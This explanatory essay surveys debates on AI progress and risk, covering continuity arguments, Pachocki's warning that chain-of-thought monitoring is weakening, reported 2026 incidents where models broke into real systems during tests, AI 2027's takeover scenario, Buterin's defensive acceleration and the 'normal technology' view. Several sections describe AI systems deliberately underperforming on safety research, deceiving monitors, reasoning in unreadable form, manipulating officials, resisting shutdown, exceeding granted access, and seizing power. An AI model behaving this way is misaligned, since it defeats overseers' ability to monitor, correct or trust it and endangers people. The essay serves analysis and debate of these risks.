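Nobody knows whether the true value is above or below 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, by Erdil and colleagues, but its standard error is 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 would not be surprising. The median estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but they are also too uncertain to settle the matter. The model also leaves out the computation that research needs for experiments, which makes progress look too fast, and holds the stock of computers fixed, which makes progress look too slow.

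### How good is the evidence for continuity?

The best evidence comes from broad collections of tests. In one study that Shah and colleagues review, researchers forecast overall scores across a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Single tasks are much harder to forecast. But a leap from guessing to more than 90 percent correct is rare, and the two examples the paper describes each followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation.

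Some apparent jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a grader gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80 percent of the time will pass about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per part it passes 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it passes 90 percent of the time. The pass rate jumps even though the share of correct parts rises gradually.

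This explanation is less reassuring than it seems, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A computer program or cyberattack with one fatal error fails. If harm requires ten steps to succeed in a row, small gains in reliability can turn a harmless system into a dangerous one without any break in the underlying trend.

This approach doesn't require perfect predictability. A surprise is manageable if it is moderate in size and confined to one skill, as long as such surprises remain rare. Releasing systems also helps, because millions of users may find an ability that the developer missed. But they may also find a technique that sharply improves a model already in wide use, giving many people an ability that has never been tested for safety.

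Shah and colleagues' plan covers only AI that equals or exceeds the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work. They accept this limit because, on a continuous path, developers can foresee the next few steps. They say they would have to rethink the plan fundamentally if a new technical approach replaced today's.

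In a later essay, *What comes after AGI?*, Google DeepMind researcher Genewein (2026) places AGI on a continuum of general intelligence and names four routes from there to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, paradigm shifts, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Like OpenAI, he treats AGI as an intermediate stage. But approximate continuity fits some of his routes better than others. It was designed for scaling, and it allows for self-improvement because research effort would rise too, whereas a paradigm shift could break it.

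### The first attempt that counts

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make an argument that doesn't depend on jumps. They reason that developers will eventually build an AI that could take over the world if it tried, after testing their safety methods only on AIs that could not. If the methods fail on that AI, nobody will be able to fix them, so they must work the first time. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

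In this scenario, capabilities could rise by 1 percent a month and the consequences of failure would still change sharply, because people could repair the damage from one system's failure but not from the next one's. OpenAI's argument from continuity doesn't address this change, since it deals mainly with how systems improve rather than when mistakes become irreversible.

In a nuclear reactor, another of the book's examples, a smooth cause can have a sharp effect. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split further nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After 1,000 generations, a million neutrons would fall to about 43 with a factor of 0.99, or grow to about 21 billion with a factor of 1.01. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, either change takes one second. An engineer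 can cross from one case to the other by moving a control rod slowly and steadily.

The same physics is also somewhat encouraging, because a reactor's readings climb steeply near the threshold and give a careful operator plenty of warning. Below the threshold, if a reactor has a steady source of neutrons, its neutron level settles at a value proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor. That level is 10 times the source at k = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942 by adding material in layers, and used measurements like these to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. They could do so because they knew from theory what to measure and where the threshold was.

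The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that weaker AI systems will provide similar warnings. Christiano made this reply to an earlier version of the argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that safety methods must work on the first critical attempt, but argued that developers can learn from experiments and failures before then. If weaker systems deceive their users or cheat at their tasks, researchers can study why, try remedies and discard the ones that fail.

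Shah and colleagues give another reason to expect early warnings. The harms they worry about most require an AI to carry out complex plans reliably, and if progress is continuous, systems will be unreliable at such plans before they become good at them. Some systems should therefore try something harmful and fail.

How well this reply works depends on why a system misbehaves. A system that is careless, or that ignores limits when pursuing its task, will probably behave that way at every level of ability, so weaker systems will show the problem openly. A system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them is harder to study, because researchers would catch it only while it was still bad at hiding them. Even then, training against the behaviour they caught might either remove the hidden aims or teach the system to hide them better, and the two results could look the same from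 outside.

More testing doesn't fully solve this. A developer who runs 1,000 tests without a failure can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, but only if real use resembles the tests. An AI that could take over has an option that no tested AI had. Christiano's reply shows that developers can learn a great deal before the critical attempt. Continuous progress helps because the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one. But that attempt is still the first, and its safety depends heavily on whether people can still tell what their systems are doing.

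### Pachocki's warning that monitoring is getting worse

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took up that problem in *An Alien Mind* in September 2026. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (Pachocki, 2026). He expected the systems of the next few years to bring further jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, and to increasingly drive their own development. He was concerned that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

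That weekend OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. This figure measures how much work AI agents do. It doesn't mean that research goes four times as fast, since people may still be slowing the parts that matter most. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, contrasted the company's account of this acceleration with its chief scientist's hope that the industry would slow down.

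OpenAI has relied mainly on reading its models' reasoning to find out whether their training worked. Its reasoning models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer. If the company rewards or penalizes only the results, a model has no direct incentive in training to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought, and people or other AI systems can look for them there.

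Pachocki wrote that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the separation it had tried to keep between reasoning and supervised text. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can now do much more without putting it into words. He thinks researchers might overcome these problems, partly by training monitors that inspect the network's internals directly. Until they do, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress.

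Fermi's team had a theory of the chain reaction in their reactor and a counter they could trust right up to the threshold. Pachocki says that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization (how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations) and are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. They therefore depend on observation, but their main way of observing is becoming less reliable. This weakens the reply that early systems will give warning, because researchers may not be able to interpret the warning.

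His conclusion is stronger than anything in the 2025 statement. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

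Much of the 2025 view remains in the essay. Pachocki still describes progress as a series of systems made possible by larger and larger computers, and thinks safety research advances together with AI. For example, monitoring a chain of thought became possible only once reasoning models existed. He wants researchers to build the safety case for each stronger system step by step. He doesn't return to the idea of a single moment when AGI arrives, and argues that AI doesn't have to match people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous.

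He is no longer confident that releasing systems will teach developers enough. In 2025 OpenAI saw the steady increase in its models' usefulness as good for safety, because people could adapt and report problems. In the 2026 essay, he gives defence against other AI as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, and says it will also be a primary focus of what OpenAI deploys. Deployment still serves safety, but now by protecting people from dangerous systems that already exist or soon will.

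The essay also brings back an outcome to aim for or avoid. Pachocki writes of "a transition to a world with incredibly intelligent machines" that has to go well and leave people still in control of the future. This is much closer to planning backward from an end state than the company's 2025 method was. But he wrote in his own name, and OpenAI did not present the essay as replacing its earlier statement.

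OpenAI still plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, and critics of this part of the plan have not changed their minds. The MIRI author objected in 2025 that an AI able to solve alignment might also be able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do either, or how far apart those two thresholds are, and the plan is lethal if OpenAI has misjudged them. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, praised Pachocki's candour but observed that automated alignment research and self-improvement need much the same abilities, and that OpenAI was not trying to steer away from self-improvement.

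Google DeepMind faces a version of this problem. Shah and colleagues also expect already aligned AI systems to help align the next ones. They point out that outside safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, cannot replace alignment for this work. Such safeguards might stop a misaligned AI from causing severe harm, but they cannot make it do its best at research that people find hard to check.

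### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers got an unplanned trial of these ideas when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their own models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

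The incidents support Christiano's reply in one respect. Models that were nowhere near taking over the world showed a dangerous tendency, and their developers were still able to investigate it. In an incident between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents kept to one limit, not manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Pachocki drew a lesson from the incident, which gave researchers useful information about where training had worked and where it had failed.

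These failures are weaker evidence for learning by deployment. They came to light in tests, so developers could learn from them without releasing anything to the public. Learning from a system's mistakes in the outside world also means that other people bear some of the harm. In this case, the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part.

The incidents also weaken the fallback in OpenAI's 2025 statement, which was to test the riskiest systems in secure, controlled settings. The settings in these incidents were neither secure nor controlled, and the testers didn't know it. This makes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument harder to answer. A configuration mistake could start the first critical attempt, which people usually picture as an approved launch, while the developer believes that testing is still under way.

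These models had also been told that nothing around them was real, so their behaviour gives little indication of what they would do if they knew the stakes. A system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and differently when it is sure that nobody is watching, is more worrying because its developer could run every available test without detecting the problem.

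## The AI 2027 scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about an AI that behaves well in every test but has aims its developers would never accept. The story runs month by month until October 2027 and then splits into two endings. In one, AI systems take over and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people stay in charge, but only a very small group has real power.

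Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, previously worked at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it livelier. The group started from the situation at the time, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped many versions before reaching one they found plausible. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

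### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that the company makes in one week. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

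| Date in the story | System | Ability | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Beats the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
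| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human at AI research | 50 |

The date for Agent-3 comes from a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. AI 2027 starts from a horizon of 30 minutes and assumes that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15 percent less time than the one before. It estimates that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of slightly more than a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that horizon requires twelve doublings, which would take 23 months on these assumptions and end around March 2027. If every doubling took four months, the same growth would take until 2029.

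The next step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, would take people about three and a half years without further help from AI. AI 2027 assumes that the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 along the way. The step would take more than eight months if the multiplier stayed at 5, and less than two if it stayed at 25. With the multiplier climbing steadily in percentage terms, the step takes about four months.

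OpenBrain's control over its AI systems weakens as its research speeds up. From March 2027, the systems reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of English. OpenBrain trains them to succeed at difficult tasks but can check their honesty only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it treats its official rules as an annoyance. It deliberately does poor work on the safety research that might expose it.

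Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some of this research, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to do it badly. Other probes suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. This evidence is not conclusive. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company working with a model that Chinese spies stole from OpenBrain in February, is only two months behind. After someone leaks the warnings to the press, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

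### The race ending

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but it keeps its original aims. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any person. It works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. By December, senior officials talk to it for hours every day.

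Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains influence by being useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Nobody notices this at the time, when the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

The rest takes two and a half years. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, whose aims also differ from what its makers intended, persuade their governments to build up arms, and robot factories spread through special economic zones. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which both countries adopt Consensus-1, a successor the AIs designed together. The public believes it will serve everyone, but it serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

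Extinction makes this ending permanent in the ordinary sense. Robots do scan the victims' brains for possible "revival", but only Consensus-1 could decide to use the scans. AI 2027 also places a point of no return in 2027, which is harder to defend. A shutdown is still physically possible then, but the people who could order it no longer want to. That is a point of no return only if no scandal, accident or quarrel can change their minds in the following months, while Agent-5 is still gaining the power to resist them.

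### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question the copies separately, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Like Agent-4, it has the wrong aims, but it reasons in English, so the researchers would notice any serious plotting.

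The researchers use Safer-1 to find a better training method, and each model they trust helps them check the next. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the US president forces its five closest American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 percent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 as Safer-4, and by then the human researchers can't keep up with the work. The slowdown has given them about half a year and a much better method, but they know they still have only one chance to get it right, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

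DeepCent's AI has the wrong aims in this ending too. It secretly offers to betray China, and Safer-4 grants it a minority share of the resources in space. Both countries then replace their chips with hardware that can run only a new AI, again called Consensus-1. Its duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or retraining. Around 2030 a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years brings elections to China. Countries join a federal world government under obvious American control.

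A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs in this order. *AI 2027* ends by arguing that this can't last, because the public will eventually demand that the committee give its power to democratic institutions. The committee must then either do so or use the AIs against democracy, in which case it could probably rule indefinitely. *AI 2027* treats both outcomes as plausible and suggests that the members would have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, long before outsiders could tell.

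Both endings therefore produce what Bostrom calls a singleton. It serves the AIs in the race ending and a group of people in the slowdown ending, though "AI 2027" doesn't specify how large that group is.

### What a scenario with two endings can show

The two endings begin with opposite votes of six to four, so two members changing sides would make the difference between extinction and survival. The close vote is a good way to show how hard the decision would be, since the evidence is ambiguous, a rival is two months behind, and the people who want to stop can't prove that they are right. AI 2027 is also open to criticism because it spells out every step. A reader who disagrees can name the first step that looks wrong, which is difficult with a general warning that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

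But a detailed story can feel more likely than it is, because each added step lowers the chance that all of it comes true. AI 2027 says that "much of this is guesswork" and places much less confidence in its forecast after 2026. It says the changes it describes in 2027 might happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. It compares guessing the plans of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

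The title "AI 2027" is misleading about when the forecasters expected AGI. In April 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because AGI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much before 2027.

The endings also leave out much of what might happen. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind and an Agent-4 that resists shutdown. Neither of the original endings includes a serious accident from which people recover, or a long period in which AI research speeds up a little and then meets diminishing returns.

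The authors described the second ending as their best guess at how people might muddle through, given luck and optimistic technical assumptions. They did not mean it as a plan, though readers could easily take it for one. *AI 2027* notes that this ending was the harder one to write because it had to get from a bad situation to a good result. The authors have since published a scenario they would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

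### Buterin's case against a clean victory

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but accepted its timetable for the sake of argument. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he disputed its last steps. He pointed out that the scenario has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, which is hard to reconcile with a population helpless against disease a year later. He also asked what would happen if both sides had the powers of advanced AI.

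He considered defenses against the tools a hostile AI might use. Buildings could have air filters, lamps and sensors to protect against biological weapons, and people could wear devices that make and inject treatments as soon as an infection begins. Bugs per thousand lines of code have fallen since 1990, so he did not expect hackers to have a permanent advantage. People could guard against persuasion by running loyal AIs on their own devices to help them judge what other AIs tell them.

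Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, quotes the argument's central comparison, which is that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters into buildings by then.

Buterin thought a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that people could gain a lot by meeting a much lower standard than winning. The race ending gives a reason to agree, because Consensus-1 delays its attack for a long time to be certain of success. Defences that left it uncertain might delay the attack further or prevent it.

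These ideas belong to a programme that he calls d/acc. Bitcoinist gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that defensive technology should advance faster than technology that helps attackers. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, discuss four areas with him:

- large-scale physical defence, including fortifications and the satellite network Starlink
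- protection against disease, for example through better ways to make vaccines
- computer security
- ways to help people judge the information they receive

Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Eliminating every threat would require universal surveillance and a dominant power to run it, and a hostile AI that captured the system could turn it against everyone. For the same reason, he worries about the common assumption that the only way forward is to build one AI hegemon, make sure it is "aligned" and help it win the race. If that plan succeeded, there would be no second-strongest AI left to install the filters. If the hegemon then turned out to have the wrong aims or the wrong owners, nobody else could resist it.

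### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo shared this worry about a single hegemon. He accepted that a friendly AI with a company behind it could block any particular attack, given careful preparation, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading AI can use mergers, lobbying or better products to keep competitors from appearing. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need an AI with the right aims, and he expected that making one would put a careful company more than three months behind.

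He was also less sure that armour is always possible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thought superintelligence was similar, in that the most powerful AIs at any time must be trustworthy, whatever the weaker ones are like.

The researcher Abram Demski commented on Kokotajlo's post that AIs would have to produce all of Buterin's defences, and that in this scenario the best AIs are all on the same side. If one defence could stop them, they could fail to produce it or make a poor version. Tom Davidson replied that this might expose them, because staff at the company could ask human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and check whether the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo answered that people would not agree on which defences mattered most. An AI could carry out impressive projects for show, neglect the few that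 would stop it, and still look no worse than a company with debatable priorities.

Davidson also doubted that being six months behind would be fatal, since both a takeover and the spread of new infrastructure would take years. The race ending partly supports him. The attack comes two and a half years after the supposed point of no return, so a defender six months behind would have about two years to install its equipment. But at Agent-4's multiplier of 50, half a year equals 25 years of ordinary progress in algorithms, unless the research reaches its limits first. The defender might install every filter it had planned and still face a kind of attack it hadn't anticipated.

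Yudkowsky had not read the essay when he replied, but he challenged the general hope that defences will stay ahead if AI progress is continuous. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. He added that Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to invest massively in fast defences. Because his examples concern what people choose to build, they make it doubtful that anyone would install Buterin's filters and sensors in time, but they don't show that these defences would fail.

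Kokotajlo conceded that he had a gut feeling real events would be much less clean than the story's ending, perhaps more like a messy war than a single decisive strike. He explained that the authors had been under pressure to keep it short and simple. He still considered humanity's position grim once a company and a government trusted a deceptive superintelligence. But a messy war could leave survivors and an unsettled result, which would make the outcome less final than the published one.

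### The forecasting record

The first part of the story contains many predictions that people can already check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75 percent.

These averages combine very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff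 that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The authors have also changed their forecasts. They use a milestone called the automated coder, the point when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
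| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. The ranges around the medians are wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

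*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives a simple calculation whose result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speedup factor minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require a factor of 20. The factor minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

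The starting figure could be very different. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave a speed-up of 4, while a study by METR gave as little as 1.04, which METR thought was too low. With the other inputs unchanged, starting at 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and starting at 1.04 delays it to spring 2030. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because of that survey's sample size and question framing.

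### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR then looked for better evidence by interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the doubled pace of progress that Christiano cited.

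The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

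*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI. Its figure of about 80 percent was a guess, and it thought other causes had probably played a part in late 2025. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in work where success is harder to judge.

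Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted this evidence because, it explained, the details could help other developers. Researchers who saw the redacted material couldn't settle the matter with it. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

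Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

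The assessment changed the AI 2027 team's forecasts more than anything else had. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly 80 percent of the speed-up METR had measured. By their reckoning, this put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50 percent.

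Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from running their existing model and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. But even in Kokotajlo's version of that model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They were not sure why the model failed, and keeping only the runs that fit doesn't fix whatever was wrong with it. Their simpler extrapolations avoid this problem and mostly give dates in the second half of 2027, though some depend on staff reports.

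### The pace and the endings

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates might be wrong, research might hit a bottleneck, or the companies could choose to stop. Even if he is right about the pace, that doesn't show which of the two endings to expect.

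The disputed parts of the story begin in September 2027, when Agent-4 has hidden aims, officials trust it anyway, and no capable rival opposes it. OpenAI's revenue and the growth of time horizons are not evidence about any of this. Even if every number in the first half of the scenario had been exactly right, it would be no clearer how likely an AI like Agent-4 would be to deceive its makers.

The pace of progress does affect the endings indirectly, by changing how much time there is to prepare. Buterin acknowledged that his arguments are stronger if progress is slower, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines give more time to develop and install defences. If filters and sensors take five years to reach most buildings, a programme that began in 2027 would be ready for an attack in 2035 but not for one in 2030. An acceleration like the one METR estimates therefore makes the race ending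 somewhat harder to prevent, though it is not evidence that an AI would attempt a takeover.

The size of the lead matters too. OpenBrain has a clear lead in the scenario, but several American companies were close together at the start of 2026. If they stay close, Buterin's second-strongest AI is more likely to exist, but it will help only if its aims are sound. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, warned that several superintelligences with the wrong aims would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

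## AI as Normal Technology: the case against a single threshold

In April 2025, the same month AI 2027 appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predicted a very different future. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. By calling such technologies "normal", they mean that people and institutions can shape how the technology spreads, and that no single invention will change everything at once. A normal technology can still have major effects and cause harm.

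The following month Narayanan and Kapoor published the shorter *AGI is not a milestone*, which argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear explosion was unmistakable and changed military strategy at once, but they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would leave businesses and governments with the same decisions they had faced the day before.

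The normal technology thesis is mainly about what happens after a capability exists, so a strong or weak new model doesn't settle it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) tells readers who came round to the thesis out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they have possibly misunderstood it. The guide also grants that the worldview might sound almost tautological. That makes it hard to test, but AI spreading through high-stakes work within a few years would clearly count against it, as would AI research that speeds itself up without limit.

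### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, and application turns it into products. In adoption, individuals start using a product, and in diffusion, whole industries reorganize around it. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: large language models, a code editor with built-in AI, individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and eventually software that people tailor closely to themselves.

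Invention is slow where learning depends on the outside world, as in driving or medicine, because results take time and failures can injure people. More research doesn't guarantee more progress. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but researchers had long concentrated on a few popular ideas.

The next obstacle is reliability. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones doctors had already spotted. Such errors are hard to find in a complex model, which is one reason institutions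 that make serious decisions about people tend to keep older and simpler methods. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of about 50 uses of prediction, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, in which most systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

Even a reliable product may have little effect until people change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected the productivity figures. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric one gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around the production line, which also required new management and differently trained workers.

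*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow diffusion and strict speed limits on AI progress. One weakness of the slow-diffusion argument is that individuals can use AI before their institutions adopt it. A hospital may take ten years to approve a diagnostic system while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones.

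A deeper problem with the comparison to electricity is that electricity couldn't help with its own adoption. Engineers and managers had to work out the new factory layouts themselves, but AI that can do nearly all cognitive work could do that planning too. This would shorten the delays caused by people having to learn. It would do less to shorten those caused by construction, clinical trials, legislation or distrust, so the historical evidence is a better guide to these delays.

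### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A brilliant adviser with no budget, staff or keys is very capable but has little power. Most arguments for a final transition assume that a sufficiently intelligent system can achieve whatever goal it has. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can let AI become very capable while limiting its power with methods common in other fields: audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the access its task requires.

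"AI as Normal Technology" also doubts that AI will far outstrip people at everything that matters for gaining power. Computers play chess far better than people do, but the paper argues that other tasks involve so much chance that skilled people already do about as well as anything could. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In AI 2027, the AI system Agent-5 depends on better-than-human persuasion to win over the government.

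As for systems with dangerous aims, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give an AI power gradually, after it has proved itself in less important work. An AI that took its instructions far too literally would fail at simple tasks, such as buying office supplies, long before anyone let it run a factory.

This argument is persuasive for incompetent systems but much weaker for deceptive ones, which would pass all of those early tests. Owners can also hand over power too quickly if their competitors are doing so. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models obtained access that nobody had intended to give them. Capability and power are separate, but people have to keep them separate, and they can do so only while they know what access their systems have.

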